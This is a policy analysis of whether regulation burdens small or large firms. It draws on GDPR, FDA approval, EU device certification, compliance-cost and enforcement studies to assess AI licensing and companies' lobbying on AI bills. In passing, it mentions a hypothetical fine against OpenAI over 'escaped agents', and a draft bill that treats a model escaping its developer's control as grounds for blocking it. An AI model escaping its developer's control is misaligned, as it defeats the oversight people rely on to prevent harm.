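The study has no clean control group, because the GDPR affected sites all over the world. The use of suppliers had also been growing before 2018, so even after it returned to its old level, it may have remained lower than it would have been without the GDPR. The one-week results are more reliable, since little else could have changed so quickly. But the study counted links, not revenue or prices, and a small supplier that lost a tenth of its sites may have survived.

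### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third during 2018. In the year around the GDPR deadline, 1.4 million apps left the store, roughly 1.1 million more than usual. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

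The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so most users would hardly have noticed. The fall in new apps may have done more damage, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that this would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. They assume that the missing apps are a random selection, so the loss would be smaller if developers mostly gave up on their weaker ideas.

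In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Only developers still in business could answer, so the survey may understate the effect.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google itself removed many of the apps that disappeared from its Play Store around the time the GDPR took effect. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was already removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, and another half million by the end of April. Apple's store, which had removed outdated apps for years, had no similar drop.

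Janßen and colleagues had considered whether changes to Google's policies explained the exits, but thought they came too early or too late. In their own comparison between countries, about 42% of apps from EU developers left in the year after the GDPR, compared with between 38% and 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The comparison doesn't show whether the GDPR affected developers everywhere or something else drove them out.

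The evidence on new apps is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. The total number of apps in Apple's store stayed level in the second quarter of 2018 even as fewer arrived, so there was probably no surge of exits there. The simplest reading is that the GDPR discouraged new apps and Google's purge removed a large share of the old ones. But there was no control group, so some of the fall in new apps could have happened because the market was already full.

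### First in line at the FDA

The GDPR is a compliance rule. The best evidence on licensing comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval companies need before they can sell new drugs or high-risk medical devices.

*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company in a new category of medical device spent 34% longer in approval than later entrants, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies a usual wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for later entrants. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. It also uses up 16% to 21% of the time the first company can expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*.

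The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, found that approval became about 40% faster once the FDA had published formal guidance for a category. Pioneers therefore probably spent much of the extra time working out what the application should contain, and their competitors benefit from that work.

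Financially constrained firms were 25% to 52% rarer among pioneers than among followers. The approval delay may be one reason, but inventing a new kind of device is expensive even without a regulator, and the comparison can't separate the two costs.

The pattern is reversed for drugs. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010) analysed 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and that the FDA later approved. The more drugs already existed for a disease, the longer the FDA took to approve the next one. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order of entry added 3.6 months to its approval time.

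The evidence suggests that later drugs for a disease wait longer for FDA approval because of weaker pressure from patients, rather than regulatory capture, in which the first companies persuade the agency to hold up their rivals. Patients and their supporters press the FDA hard for a decision when a disease has no treatment, but ease off once a drug is available. Zucker found that the size of the effect depended on the disease and not on the firm.

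Large drug companies also get faster approval. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, examined 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of the drugs from the largest companies (those with more than $13.4 billion in sales) but only 15% of those from small ones.

FDA officials know how a frequent applicant runs its trials and factories, so they have less to check. This familiarity explained between 30% and 55% of the advantage, and as much as 70% when combined with the benefit of early entry. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect approval three months sooner.

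Carpenter and colleagues also looked for political influence and found no consistent sign of it. Foreign companies waited about two months less than American ones, and older companies waited longer than younger ones. Neither result would be expected if well-connected domestic firms were using political influence to shorten their waits.

Both studies cover only drugs that companies submitted. A small firm that gives up during clinical trials, which the FDA also supervises, doesn't appear in the data, so the true advantage of large firms may be bigger than they estimate. Zucker's sample also leaves out drugs that never won approval. Carpenter and colleagues found that leaving these out roughly halved their estimate of the effect of company size. The effect of entry order is less certain, since in the 2004 study it disappeared when they compared drugs within broad categories of disease.

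An AI regulator could produce both patterns at once. The first model with a new ability would be hard to assess, as a new kind of device is, and its developer would usually be a large incumbent. Rivals could then get similar models approved more easily. But the incumbent would also submit the most models, and officials would come to know it well.

A short review may also lead regulators to make different mistakes about large and small firms. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator that sees a firm's tests but knows less about the product than the firm does. When testing is brief, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms, which can test cheaply, and to reject good products from small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. AI companies release new models every few months, so brief testing seems more likely.

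### What happened when approval became easier

If licensing keeps small firms out, they should enter when a government relaxes it. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. New devices in Class III, the riskiest, generally need full approval. Most in Class II go through a lighter review, and most in Class I need no review before sale. The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class.

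*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared medical device types before and after they moved to a less strict regulatory class with types that stayed in the same class. More firms entered after the rules were relaxed, and prices fell for medical procedures that used the devices. According to a brief on the study from the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 200% compared with the control groups after a move from Class III to Class II. After a move from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 50%. Innovation increased most among smaller firms and firms with little experience of regulation.

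Similar device types that stayed in their old class had no such boom, so a general advance in technology is an unlikely explanation. But the FDA chose which types to move, and if it picked devices that companies were already eager to improve, some of the growth would have come anyway. The results also come from devices that doctors had used for years. An AI regulator would have to license models that nobody has used yet, and would know much less about their dangers.

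A regulator can also help inexperienced firms while still requiring approval. The FDA's breakthrough programme gives closer guidance to companies with promising drugs for serious diseases. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that it shortened clinical development by 23%, with no change in the drugs' later safety record, and that the effect was largest for less experienced firms. This fits Stern's finding about published guidance, since experienced companies already know what the FDA wants.

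The expected wait may also affect which products companies try to develop. Researchers at the Mercatus Center found that drug categories where past FDA reviews had taken three months longer had, on average, one fewer drug in development. But the FDA may take longer to review drugs that are harder to develop, so the wait may not be the cause.

### Does approval make newcomers credible?

Approval can also help a small firm, because it gives customers a reason to trust a company they have never heard of. A well-known company needs approval less. On this argument, a licence could increase competition even though it costs money to get.

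The evidence that licensing can help small firms compete is mostly indirect. When the GDPR took effect, websites had no simple way to check whether a small advertising supplier complied, and they overwhelmingly kept Google. A trusted certificate might have helped some of the small suppliers keep their customers. A start-up selling an AI model to hospitals could benefit in the same way from passing a government test that its larger rivals also had to pass.

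Rogers' results suggest the opposite. Unknown firms' innovation grew the most after the FDA relaxed approval, but those firms should have suffered if approval had mainly helped them win customers. However, buyers already understood those devices well, so they learned little from official approval. Approval would be more useful for a new kind of product whose quality buyers can't judge, as is often the case with AI models.

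The timing of approval also affects competition. If officials approve familiar companies first, as the FDA seems to do, an unknown company gets approval only after its better-known competitor has signed up the customers.

### Waiting for a European certificate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation shows how small firms fare when private assessors, rather than officials, decide who may sell. Most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a "notified body", a company that a government has authorised to assess them. The EU AI Act uses the same method for some high-risk systems, and the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would also use private assessors.

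Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, report a 2024 survey of manufacturers by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. Among other things, it covered how long the assessment of a product's technical documentation took:

| Median time, in months | Large companies | Small and medium-sized companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic tests: waiting for the review to start | 4.6 | 4.5 |
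| Diagnostic tests: review | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Other devices: waiting for the review to start | 6 | 3 |
| Other devices: review | 13.7 | 14.3 |

Small companies had slightly longer reviews than larger ones but didn't wait longer for them to start. The whole process, including issuing the certificate, took 19 to 22 months on average for devices other than diagnostic tests. Small and larger companies therefore face a similar delay, but it is harder on a start-up with only one product. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a paper on medical software, also found that lack of knowledge about the rules can keep companies out of the market, especially start-ups.

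These figures are weak evidence about which firms get shut out. The survey was voluntary and covered only manufacturers with certificates or applications in progress, so it missed those that gave up. The three stages for a large company's device also add up to about 24 months, more than the reported total. Some difference is normal when adding medians, but Azamatov and colleagues could not explain one this large.

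A shortage of notified bodies has reportedly created long queues and led some manufacturers to withdraw low-margin products. Better data should be available in 2028, when every notified body has to start publishing how long its assessments take.

### Compliance costs peak at medium-sized firms

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that compliance costs across the American economy don't follow the pattern predicted by the theory of fixed costs, in which small firms spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance.

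"The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States" estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance. It scores 19,636 occupational tasks from a US government database, such as preparing environmental reports, by how closely each relates to regulation. It then combines the scores with wage data for about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.3% on a narrow definition of compliance and 3.3% on a broad one that includes tax.

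The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms of around that size spend a share 47% larger than the smallest firms do and 18% larger than the largest do. If the smallest firms spent 1% of wages, those with about 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Compliance cost per employee rises with firm size up to 500 employees, then falls. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions, since many rules don't apply until a firm reaches a certain size. Above 500 employees, firms can hand the work to specialists, which lowers the cost per employee. In 14 million job advertisements, medium-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

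The method omits the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, as well as fees for outside lawyers and accountants. These costs probably weigh more on small firms. Outside advisers account for only 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys, but a firm with ten employees may rely on them much more than the average firm. And because the method assigns everyone in an occupation the same mix of tasks, it can miss paperwork that a founder does in the evenings.

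Even so, the result shows that small firms don't necessarily pay the most when the law exempts them. Under California's AI law, the companies most like Trebbi's medium-sized firms would be those with revenue just over $500 million. They must produce the same framework and reports as Google, with far fewer people to write them.

### French firms at 50 employees

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees.

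In most economies the number of firms declines smoothly as size increases, but France has too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. The size of this distortion shows how much firms will give up to avoid the laws that apply from 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, which would be €46,000 a year for a firm with 50 employees who each cost €40,000.

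Small firms gained because they didn't have to pay this cost. It made larger firms hire less, which tends to lower wages and so also makes hiring cheaper for exempt firms. An earlier version of the paper estimated the total loss at less than 1% of national income if wages can fall freely, but more than 5% if they can't, because the workers firms no longer want then become unemployed.

All of these estimates rely on an economic model of how big French firms would have grown without the threshold, which nobody can observe directly. But the gap at 50 employees is visible in the raw data and is hard to explain except by the laws.

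### How far these industries resemble AI

The comparison with AI depends on which developers a law covers. The table compares a rough description of each industry with the development of the most capable models.

| Case | Firms affected | Largest cost of entering | How easily rivals can copy | Speed of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web suppliers and apps | Very many | Writing software; usually low | Easily; the Play Store was full of clones | Fast |
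| New drugs | Fewer, many of them large | Clinical trials | With difficulty while patents last | Slow |
| Medical devices | Many, mostly small | Development and testing | Moderately easily | Moderate |
| French firms near 50 employees | Thousands, in all industries | Varies | Varies | Mostly slow |
| Most capable AI models | About five leading laboratories | Training, often over $100 million | Within months; at once if the weights are public | Very fast |

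The app study is a fair comparison for China's filing system, which also covers many small developers, but a poor one for California's law, which may cover only a few companies. Averages also mean little with so few firms. If two of five equal companies merged, the concentration index would rise from 2,000 to 2,800. This 40% increase is more than twice the increase in the first week of the GDPR.

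Fixed compliance costs are probably a weak barrier at the frontier. A $2 million compliance duty adds about 1.5% to the cost of a $130 million training run, while the delay that Stern measured added at least 7% to the cost of a device. Fixed costs matter much more to small firms that adapt models, so the evidence from apps is most relevant to them, while the evidence on approval times is most relevant to companies that train the models.

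A delay hurts the leading firm much more in AI than in medicine because rivals can copy it sooner. If 7.2 months is 16% to 21% of the time that the first maker of a medical device has the market to itself, that time is about three to four years. The best closed AI models may lead open-weight ones by only about three months, so a 7.2-month review would last more than twice as long as that lead over a rival that didn't have to wait.

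AI also changes too fast for a process like Europe's device certification. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that waits 20 months for a certificate will be competing with models that cost about a twentieth as much to train.

The French result probably applies least to AI, because fast-growing AI companies have little reason to stay below a revenue threshold. The familiarity effect from drug approval could be stronger in AI than in medicine, because developers release models so often. At the FDA, six submissions were associated with a three-month advantage. An incumbent that releases six models a year would reach that number in one year, while a newcomer that can afford only one training run every two years would need twelve years.

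## Do regulators in other fields punish small firms or large ones more?

Compliance costs fall on firms that try to obey the rules. Who gets punished for breaking them is a separate question, and the answer depends a lot on how people count. Suppose a regulator supervises 10 large firms with $10 billion in revenue each and 1,000 small firms with $5 million each, and has the following (invented) record for one year:

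| Measure | Large firms | Small firms | Treated more harshly on this measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms fined | 4 | 60 | Small |
| Share of firms fined | 40% | 6% | Large |
| Total fines | $200 million | $3 million | Large |
| Average fine as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 1% | Small |
| Serious violations fined, out of all committed | 4 of 40 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | Small |

A critic could use this record to accuse the regulator of treating either small or large firms unfairly. The last row comes closest to what most people mean by uneven enforcement, because it compares firms that broke the rules. But calculating it requires a count of all violations, including those the regulator never discovered. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as comparing the penalties of firms that were caught or studying what happens where officials are not allowed to inspect small firms.

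### Brokers and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US financial markets, including broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. In *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, Gadinis (2012) found that defendants from big broker-dealers fared better than those from small ones. The sample, described in the earlier *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (Gadinis, 2009), consisted of every SEC action against broker-dealers in 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007. Firms listed on a stock exchange counted as big.

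The SEC charged the company but no employees in 40% of its actions against big firms, compared with 10% for small firms. Employees of big firms had a 44% chance of facing their case in court rather than in the SEC's internal proceedings, compared with 73% for employees of small firms. Courts were more likely to ban a defendant from the industry. Even in the internal proceedings, 25% of small-firm defendants received permanent bans, compared with 5% of big-firm defendants. Fines were about the same for both groups.

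The results on courts and bans held after Gadinis controlled for the type of violation and for the harm to investors, measured by how much money the defendants had to give up.

Later evidence on the SEC is mostly consistent with this, though it has weaker controls. Some settlements automatically strip a firm of privileges, such as easier access to private investors, unless the SEC grants a waiver. Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018) draws on an analysis, conducted with the law professor Urska Velikonja, of 1,620 settlements over ten years. Of these, 762 triggered the penalty, but the SEC waived it in 197, mostly for major banks and investment firms. Nearly all of the other 565 cases involved smaller firms or individuals. JPMorgan settled seven such cases unrelated to the financial crisis and got a waiver in each.

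The SEC publishes the waivers it grants but not those it refuses, so we can't tell from these figures how many small firms asked for one. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) studied auditors in 533 cases of misrepresented accounts. They found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93, and was significantly less likely to do so when the auditor was one of the largest accounting firms.

InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports a law firm's count of formal actions by FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers under federal law. The law firm counted 103 actions against small firms in 2025, up 27% in a year, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. It also found that actions against small firms had risen by over 90% since 2020. FINRA replied that the increase was much smaller.

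With more than 2,900 small firms, 103 actions is about one for every 28. Whether that is a lot depends on what it is compared with, because small firms make up 89% of FINRA's members but large firms employ about 82% of the salespeople, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA snapshot shows concentration in largest firms, coastal states*. If every salesperson is equally likely to break a rule, most violations happen at large firms. FINRA's *Key Statistics* also says that formal actions leave out many investigations that ended informally or with no action. If large firms get informal endings more often, the formal count understates how often they are investigated.

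### Fines under the GDPR

Measured in euros, European data protection fines have fallen mostly on large companies. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), a running count by the law firm CMS, lists 2,685 recorded fines worth about €6.11 billion by March 2026. The ten largest, all against Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and Uber, were worth €4.21 billion, or 69% of the total. Meta alone accounted for 45% of the value of all fines since 2018.

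The pattern is different for the number of fines. The EDPB (2026), the board that coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, lists 2,161 fines for 2025. The table shows five of the countries.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
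| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.47 million | €865 |

Slovakia issued a quarter of all the fines but collected 0.04% of the money. In Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, one fine on TikTok made up all but €773,000 of the total. Two fines made up almost 98% of the French total, according to *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), the annual review by France's regulator, CNIL.

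Most small fines get no publicity, so press coverage gives the impression that regulators punish almost nobody except large technology companies. CMS added only 440 fines to its count in a year, about a fifth of the number that national regulators reported for 2025. *France built a GDPR fining machine, and it runs on complaints*, from the newsletter whereismyprivacy, reports that the French regulator issued 23 sanctions in roughly the first half of 2026, averaging about €5,800, without naming any of the companies.

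Relative to their size, small and large firms may receive similar fines. Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion was about 1% of its 2022 revenue. A €5,800 fine would be about the same share for a business with €500,000 in revenue.

None of these sources sorts the fined companies by size, so the share of small firms that get fined is unknown. A high number of fines doesn't necessarily mean many small firms paid them, since one Spanish telecommunications company has received more than 100. Large companies can afford to contest their fines for years. A court in Luxembourg set aside Amazon's €746 million fine, according to CMS, and the EDPB lists Meta's challenge to the decision behind its €1.2 billion fine as still in progress.

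### Workplaces that inspectors may not visit

American workplace safety law is the clearest case of officials sparing small firms. Congress bars the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from carrying out routine inspections of employers with 10 or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates. OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations Under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2026) updated the list of those industries in January.

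Since 1976, Congress has also exempted farms with 10 or fewer hired workers and no labour camp from OSHA enforcement, however dangerous the work. California, Oregon and Washington run their own safety programmes and inspect small farms anyway. *Does the Small Farm Exemption Cost Lives?* (Somervell and Conway, 2011) compared agricultural death rates in these three states with those in other states from 1993 to 2007. Every year, the rate in the other states was about 1.6 to 3 times as high. In 2003, the rate was 11.4 per 100,000 workers in the three states and about 28 to 32 elsewhere.

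If the whole country had matched the three states' death rate, roughly 1,000 fewer people would have died over five years. But the exemption probably explains only part of the gap. Deaths in other industries, which the farm exemption doesn't affect, were also 1.3 to 1.6 times as high outside the three states. The states also differ in terrain, crops and workers, and Somervell and Conway couldn't tell which deaths happened on small farms.

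Better evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from California, where safety officials randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. These workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar ones that officials didn't inspect, with no measurable loss of jobs or sales, according to Claims Journal's *Study* (2012), a news report on research published in *Science*. Exempting small employers from inspections therefore gives up a real benefit.

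A fine that isn't adjusted for size can also hurt a small workplace more. The average OSHA fine is roughly $5,000, which is $500 per worker at a plant with 10 people and $10 per worker at one with 500. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that were inspected but not fined. Plants fined more than $100 per worker became about 70% more likely to close. Those with lower fines became about half as likely to close and hired about 5% more workers.

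Watson's explanation depends more on the hazard than on the size of the plant. Washing clothes contaminated with lead is cheap and keeps workers healthy, so a requirement to do it can leave a plant better off. Filtering methylene chloride, a solvent, out of the air is expensive and brings the plant little benefit, and OSHA sets much higher fines for failing to do it. The study therefore doesn't show that fines drive small plants out of business, though a flat $5,000 fine would exceed $100 per worker at any plant with fewer than 50 workers.

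### Do large firms break fewer rules?

Large firms might receive lighter penalties because they behave better. They have compliance departments, and one law professor told Roll Call that this is why they get most of the SEC's waivers. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* also notes that small workplaces have higher rates of deaths and serious injuries, though a small workplace can belong to a large company.

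Large firms may also break rules less obviously. If the owner of a five-person brokerage steals from a client, investigators know whom to charge. At a bank, the same loss might result from decisions in several departments, none of them clearly illegal. This difference could explain some of the gap between 40% and 10% in company-only cases, since the owner of a small firm is often the person who broke the rule.

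Gadinis tested this argument by reading cases in which managers had failed to supervise their staff, because compliance systems should matter most in those cases. The failures at big and small firms were almost indistinguishable. The difference in penalties also persisted in cases where both kinds of firm had probably hired outside lawyers, so better legal advice doesn't seem to explain it.

But the study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring. If the SEC pursues small firms only when the evidence is overwhelming, but opens weaker cases against famous banks because the public expects it to, big firms would get lighter penalties even from fair officials. If it pursues big firms only for their worst conduct, the study understates how leniently it treats them. Random inspections avoid this problem because officials don't choose whom to investigate.

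Uneven penalties can also be efficient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* describes four economists' model of SEC enforcement. They estimated that applying the same penalty schedule to every firm would raise enforcement costs and barely reduce misreporting. But they included only firms with above-median market value, so the result concerns differences among larger companies.

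### Why officials choose the cases they do

Executives of small brokerages complain that FINRA needs a steady number of cases and picks on firms that can't afford to fight, according to InvestmentNews. This could happen even if officials have no bias against small firms, because simpler cases take less staff time. In two years, an office with ten lawyers could handle two cases that each occupy five of them, or 240 cases that each take one lawyer a month. In France, 67 of the regulator's 83 sanctions in 2025 came through a simplified procedure that it uses for less complex cases.

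An AI regulator under pressure to show activity would probably do the same and fine small firms for missing registrations, which are easy to prove. This could happen in China or under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. It's much less likely in California, where the penalties apply only to large developers.

Publicity leads officials to pursue large firms. After the financial crisis, several American agencies often pursued the same bank for the same misconduct, and a penalty against one bank made similar penalties against others more likely. Roll Call reports that fourteen banks each paid more than $1 billion over ten years. If AI enforcement followed this pattern, a fine against OpenAI over its escaped agents would make cases against other leading developers more likely, but regulators would not look for the same fault at little-known companies.

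Large firms have more to bargain with. They can offer a big payment in return for keeping their executives out of the case, and officials worry that a harsher penalty would hurt customers and investors. An AI regulator might hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of hospitals and software companies use, and settle for a fine and a promise to improve. Withdrawing a start-up's model would cause much less disruption. Gadinis also found tentative signs that SEC officials go easier on firms that might later employ them. That could be a bigger problem in AI, where regulators and leading developers compete for the same few specialists.

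Compliance staff have mixed effects on how often a firm gets punished. A large developer with a team that records incidents will report more of them than a small one that never noticed its own, so it will appear more often in official records, but it might get lighter penalties for cooperating. Small firms are more likely to get into trouble by not replying to regulators. The CNIL punished 14 companies and self-employed professionals in 2025 for ignoring its requests. The AI Office could also punish a start-up that overlooks a letter.

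These causes will be hard to tell apart in AI. Gadinis could compare many firms that had committed similar violations, but a regulator that oversees about five leading laboratories may go years without seeing two similar cases.

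## Does large developers' support for licensing show capture?

Critics often judge AI regulation by who asked for it, because there are so few leading laboratories to compare. After OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing in 2023, some people concluded that the companies wanted to shut out smaller rivals. They called this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

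### A strict test

In the classic account of capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that one of the favours they seek is control over the entry of new rivals. Later researchers added "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules it has to follow. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most people who warn about capture in AI still mean only Stigler's kind.

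In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should show that the industry meant to shift the rules, that its actions did shift them, and that the public is worse off as a result. Showing that a rule helps incumbents is not enough. For example, the FDA's faster approval of drugs that enter a market early seems to owe more to patients than to companies.

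Harm to the public is often the hardest part of capture to show, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. A licence that delayed a dangerous model and also protected an incumbent would serve some of these goals and damage others.

A company can also sincerely support a rule that benefits it. Suppose an incumbent already spends $50 million a year on safety tests and a rival of the same size spends nothing. A law requiring the tests would cost the incumbent nothing extra and the rival $50 million a year. The incumbent would gain an advantage whether it cares about safety, market share or both. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices so that competitors have to match them.

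Support for licensing in general is weak evidence of motive. Suppose a company that sincerely fears its technology has a 60% chance of calling for licences, and one that only wants to block rivals has a 50% chance. A call for licences then multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by only 1.2 (0.6 / 0.5). A company's response to an actual bill can be stronger evidence. If a sincere company would oppose a strict bill 20% of the time and a company that wants weak rules would oppose it 80% of the time, opposition multiplies the odds that the company wants weak rules by four.

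### The calls for licences in 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. Microsoft soon published a plan for licensing "highly capable" models, Axios reported. The company acknowledged that defining such models would be one of the first difficulties and proposed defining them by compute in the meantime.

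Senator Josh Hawley also wanted licences but told Axios he didn't want a regime that "only the major corporate players can comply with". Senator Richard Blumenthal said developers with fewer resources could comply, but he didn't describe how.

OpenAI and Microsoft both said they wanted to spare smaller developers. Microsoft aimed its licensing plan at a small number of very advanced models. In the same month as Altman's testimony, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

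Some large companies did not support licensing. Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies, and IBM warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for the many firms that supply and adapt AI models. Meta, which released open-weight models, had no position on licensing when Axios wrote about the debate. But in October 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

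Small developers and free-market groups worried about competition. Stability AI, a start-up known for open image generators, was hesitant about a dividing line that let a handful of firms continue advanced research and kept others out. Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* that a promising start-up would have a reason to stay small, because growing would bring compliance costs that OpenAI could easily afford.

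Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations from companies that would benefit from light regulation, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among others. The firm invests in AI start-ups, and in 2023 it announced that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation.

Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, told Axios of a different worry, that companies might welcome regulation in general and then find fault with every specific bill.

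### How companies treated the state bills

Barrett's worry proved largely justified in California. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill required no licence, so in that respect it was weaker than what Altman had requested. OpenAI said that Congress, not a state, should regulate the risks of frontier models.

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, including dropping a planned state agency for frontier models, and the legislature made several of them. The company then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is fairly good evidence of influence, but not of capture. Whether the changes harmed the public depends on whether the agency would have done useful work.

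Altman later opposed requiring approval before release, telling a Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. If OpenAI had wanted licences as a lasting barrier against rivals, it gave up that plan within two years.

The companies disagreed again over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, praising its exemptions for start-ups and noting that it would hold all covered models to a standard several leading laboratories already followed. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. Most start-ups had not joined them, so this would mainly have helped large developers, though SB 53 exempted most start-ups anyway.

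Both companies welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she had negotiated a weaker final version. Investors were less supportive. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already chosen the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a fund planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to help candidates who favoured lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the Massachusetts Senate's AI safety bill, while OpenAI objected and recommended a requirement closer to one in Illinois.

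### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's proposals for Congress are the most detailed evidence of what a large developer wants. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators and pay fines that rise with global revenue if they break the rules. It also sets out several ways the government could block dangerous models.

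These duties would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

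Of the four invented developers, the framework would cover the incumbent and probably the laboratory, which spends $1.8 billion a year. It would exempt the fine-tuning firm and the foreign open-weight developer, which has $80 million in revenue. Exempting the open-weight developer would be odd if the aim were to protect the incumbent from competition, because that developer gives away a competing product. But the framework would bind the laboratory, the newcomer most likely to match the incumbent's models.

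Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the export controls on two of Anthropic's models to June 12, two days after the framework. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. It therefore had recent reasons to fear officials with wide discretion.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack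 or a model escaping its developer's control.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model under the draft bill, and that it would need a court order to do so. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

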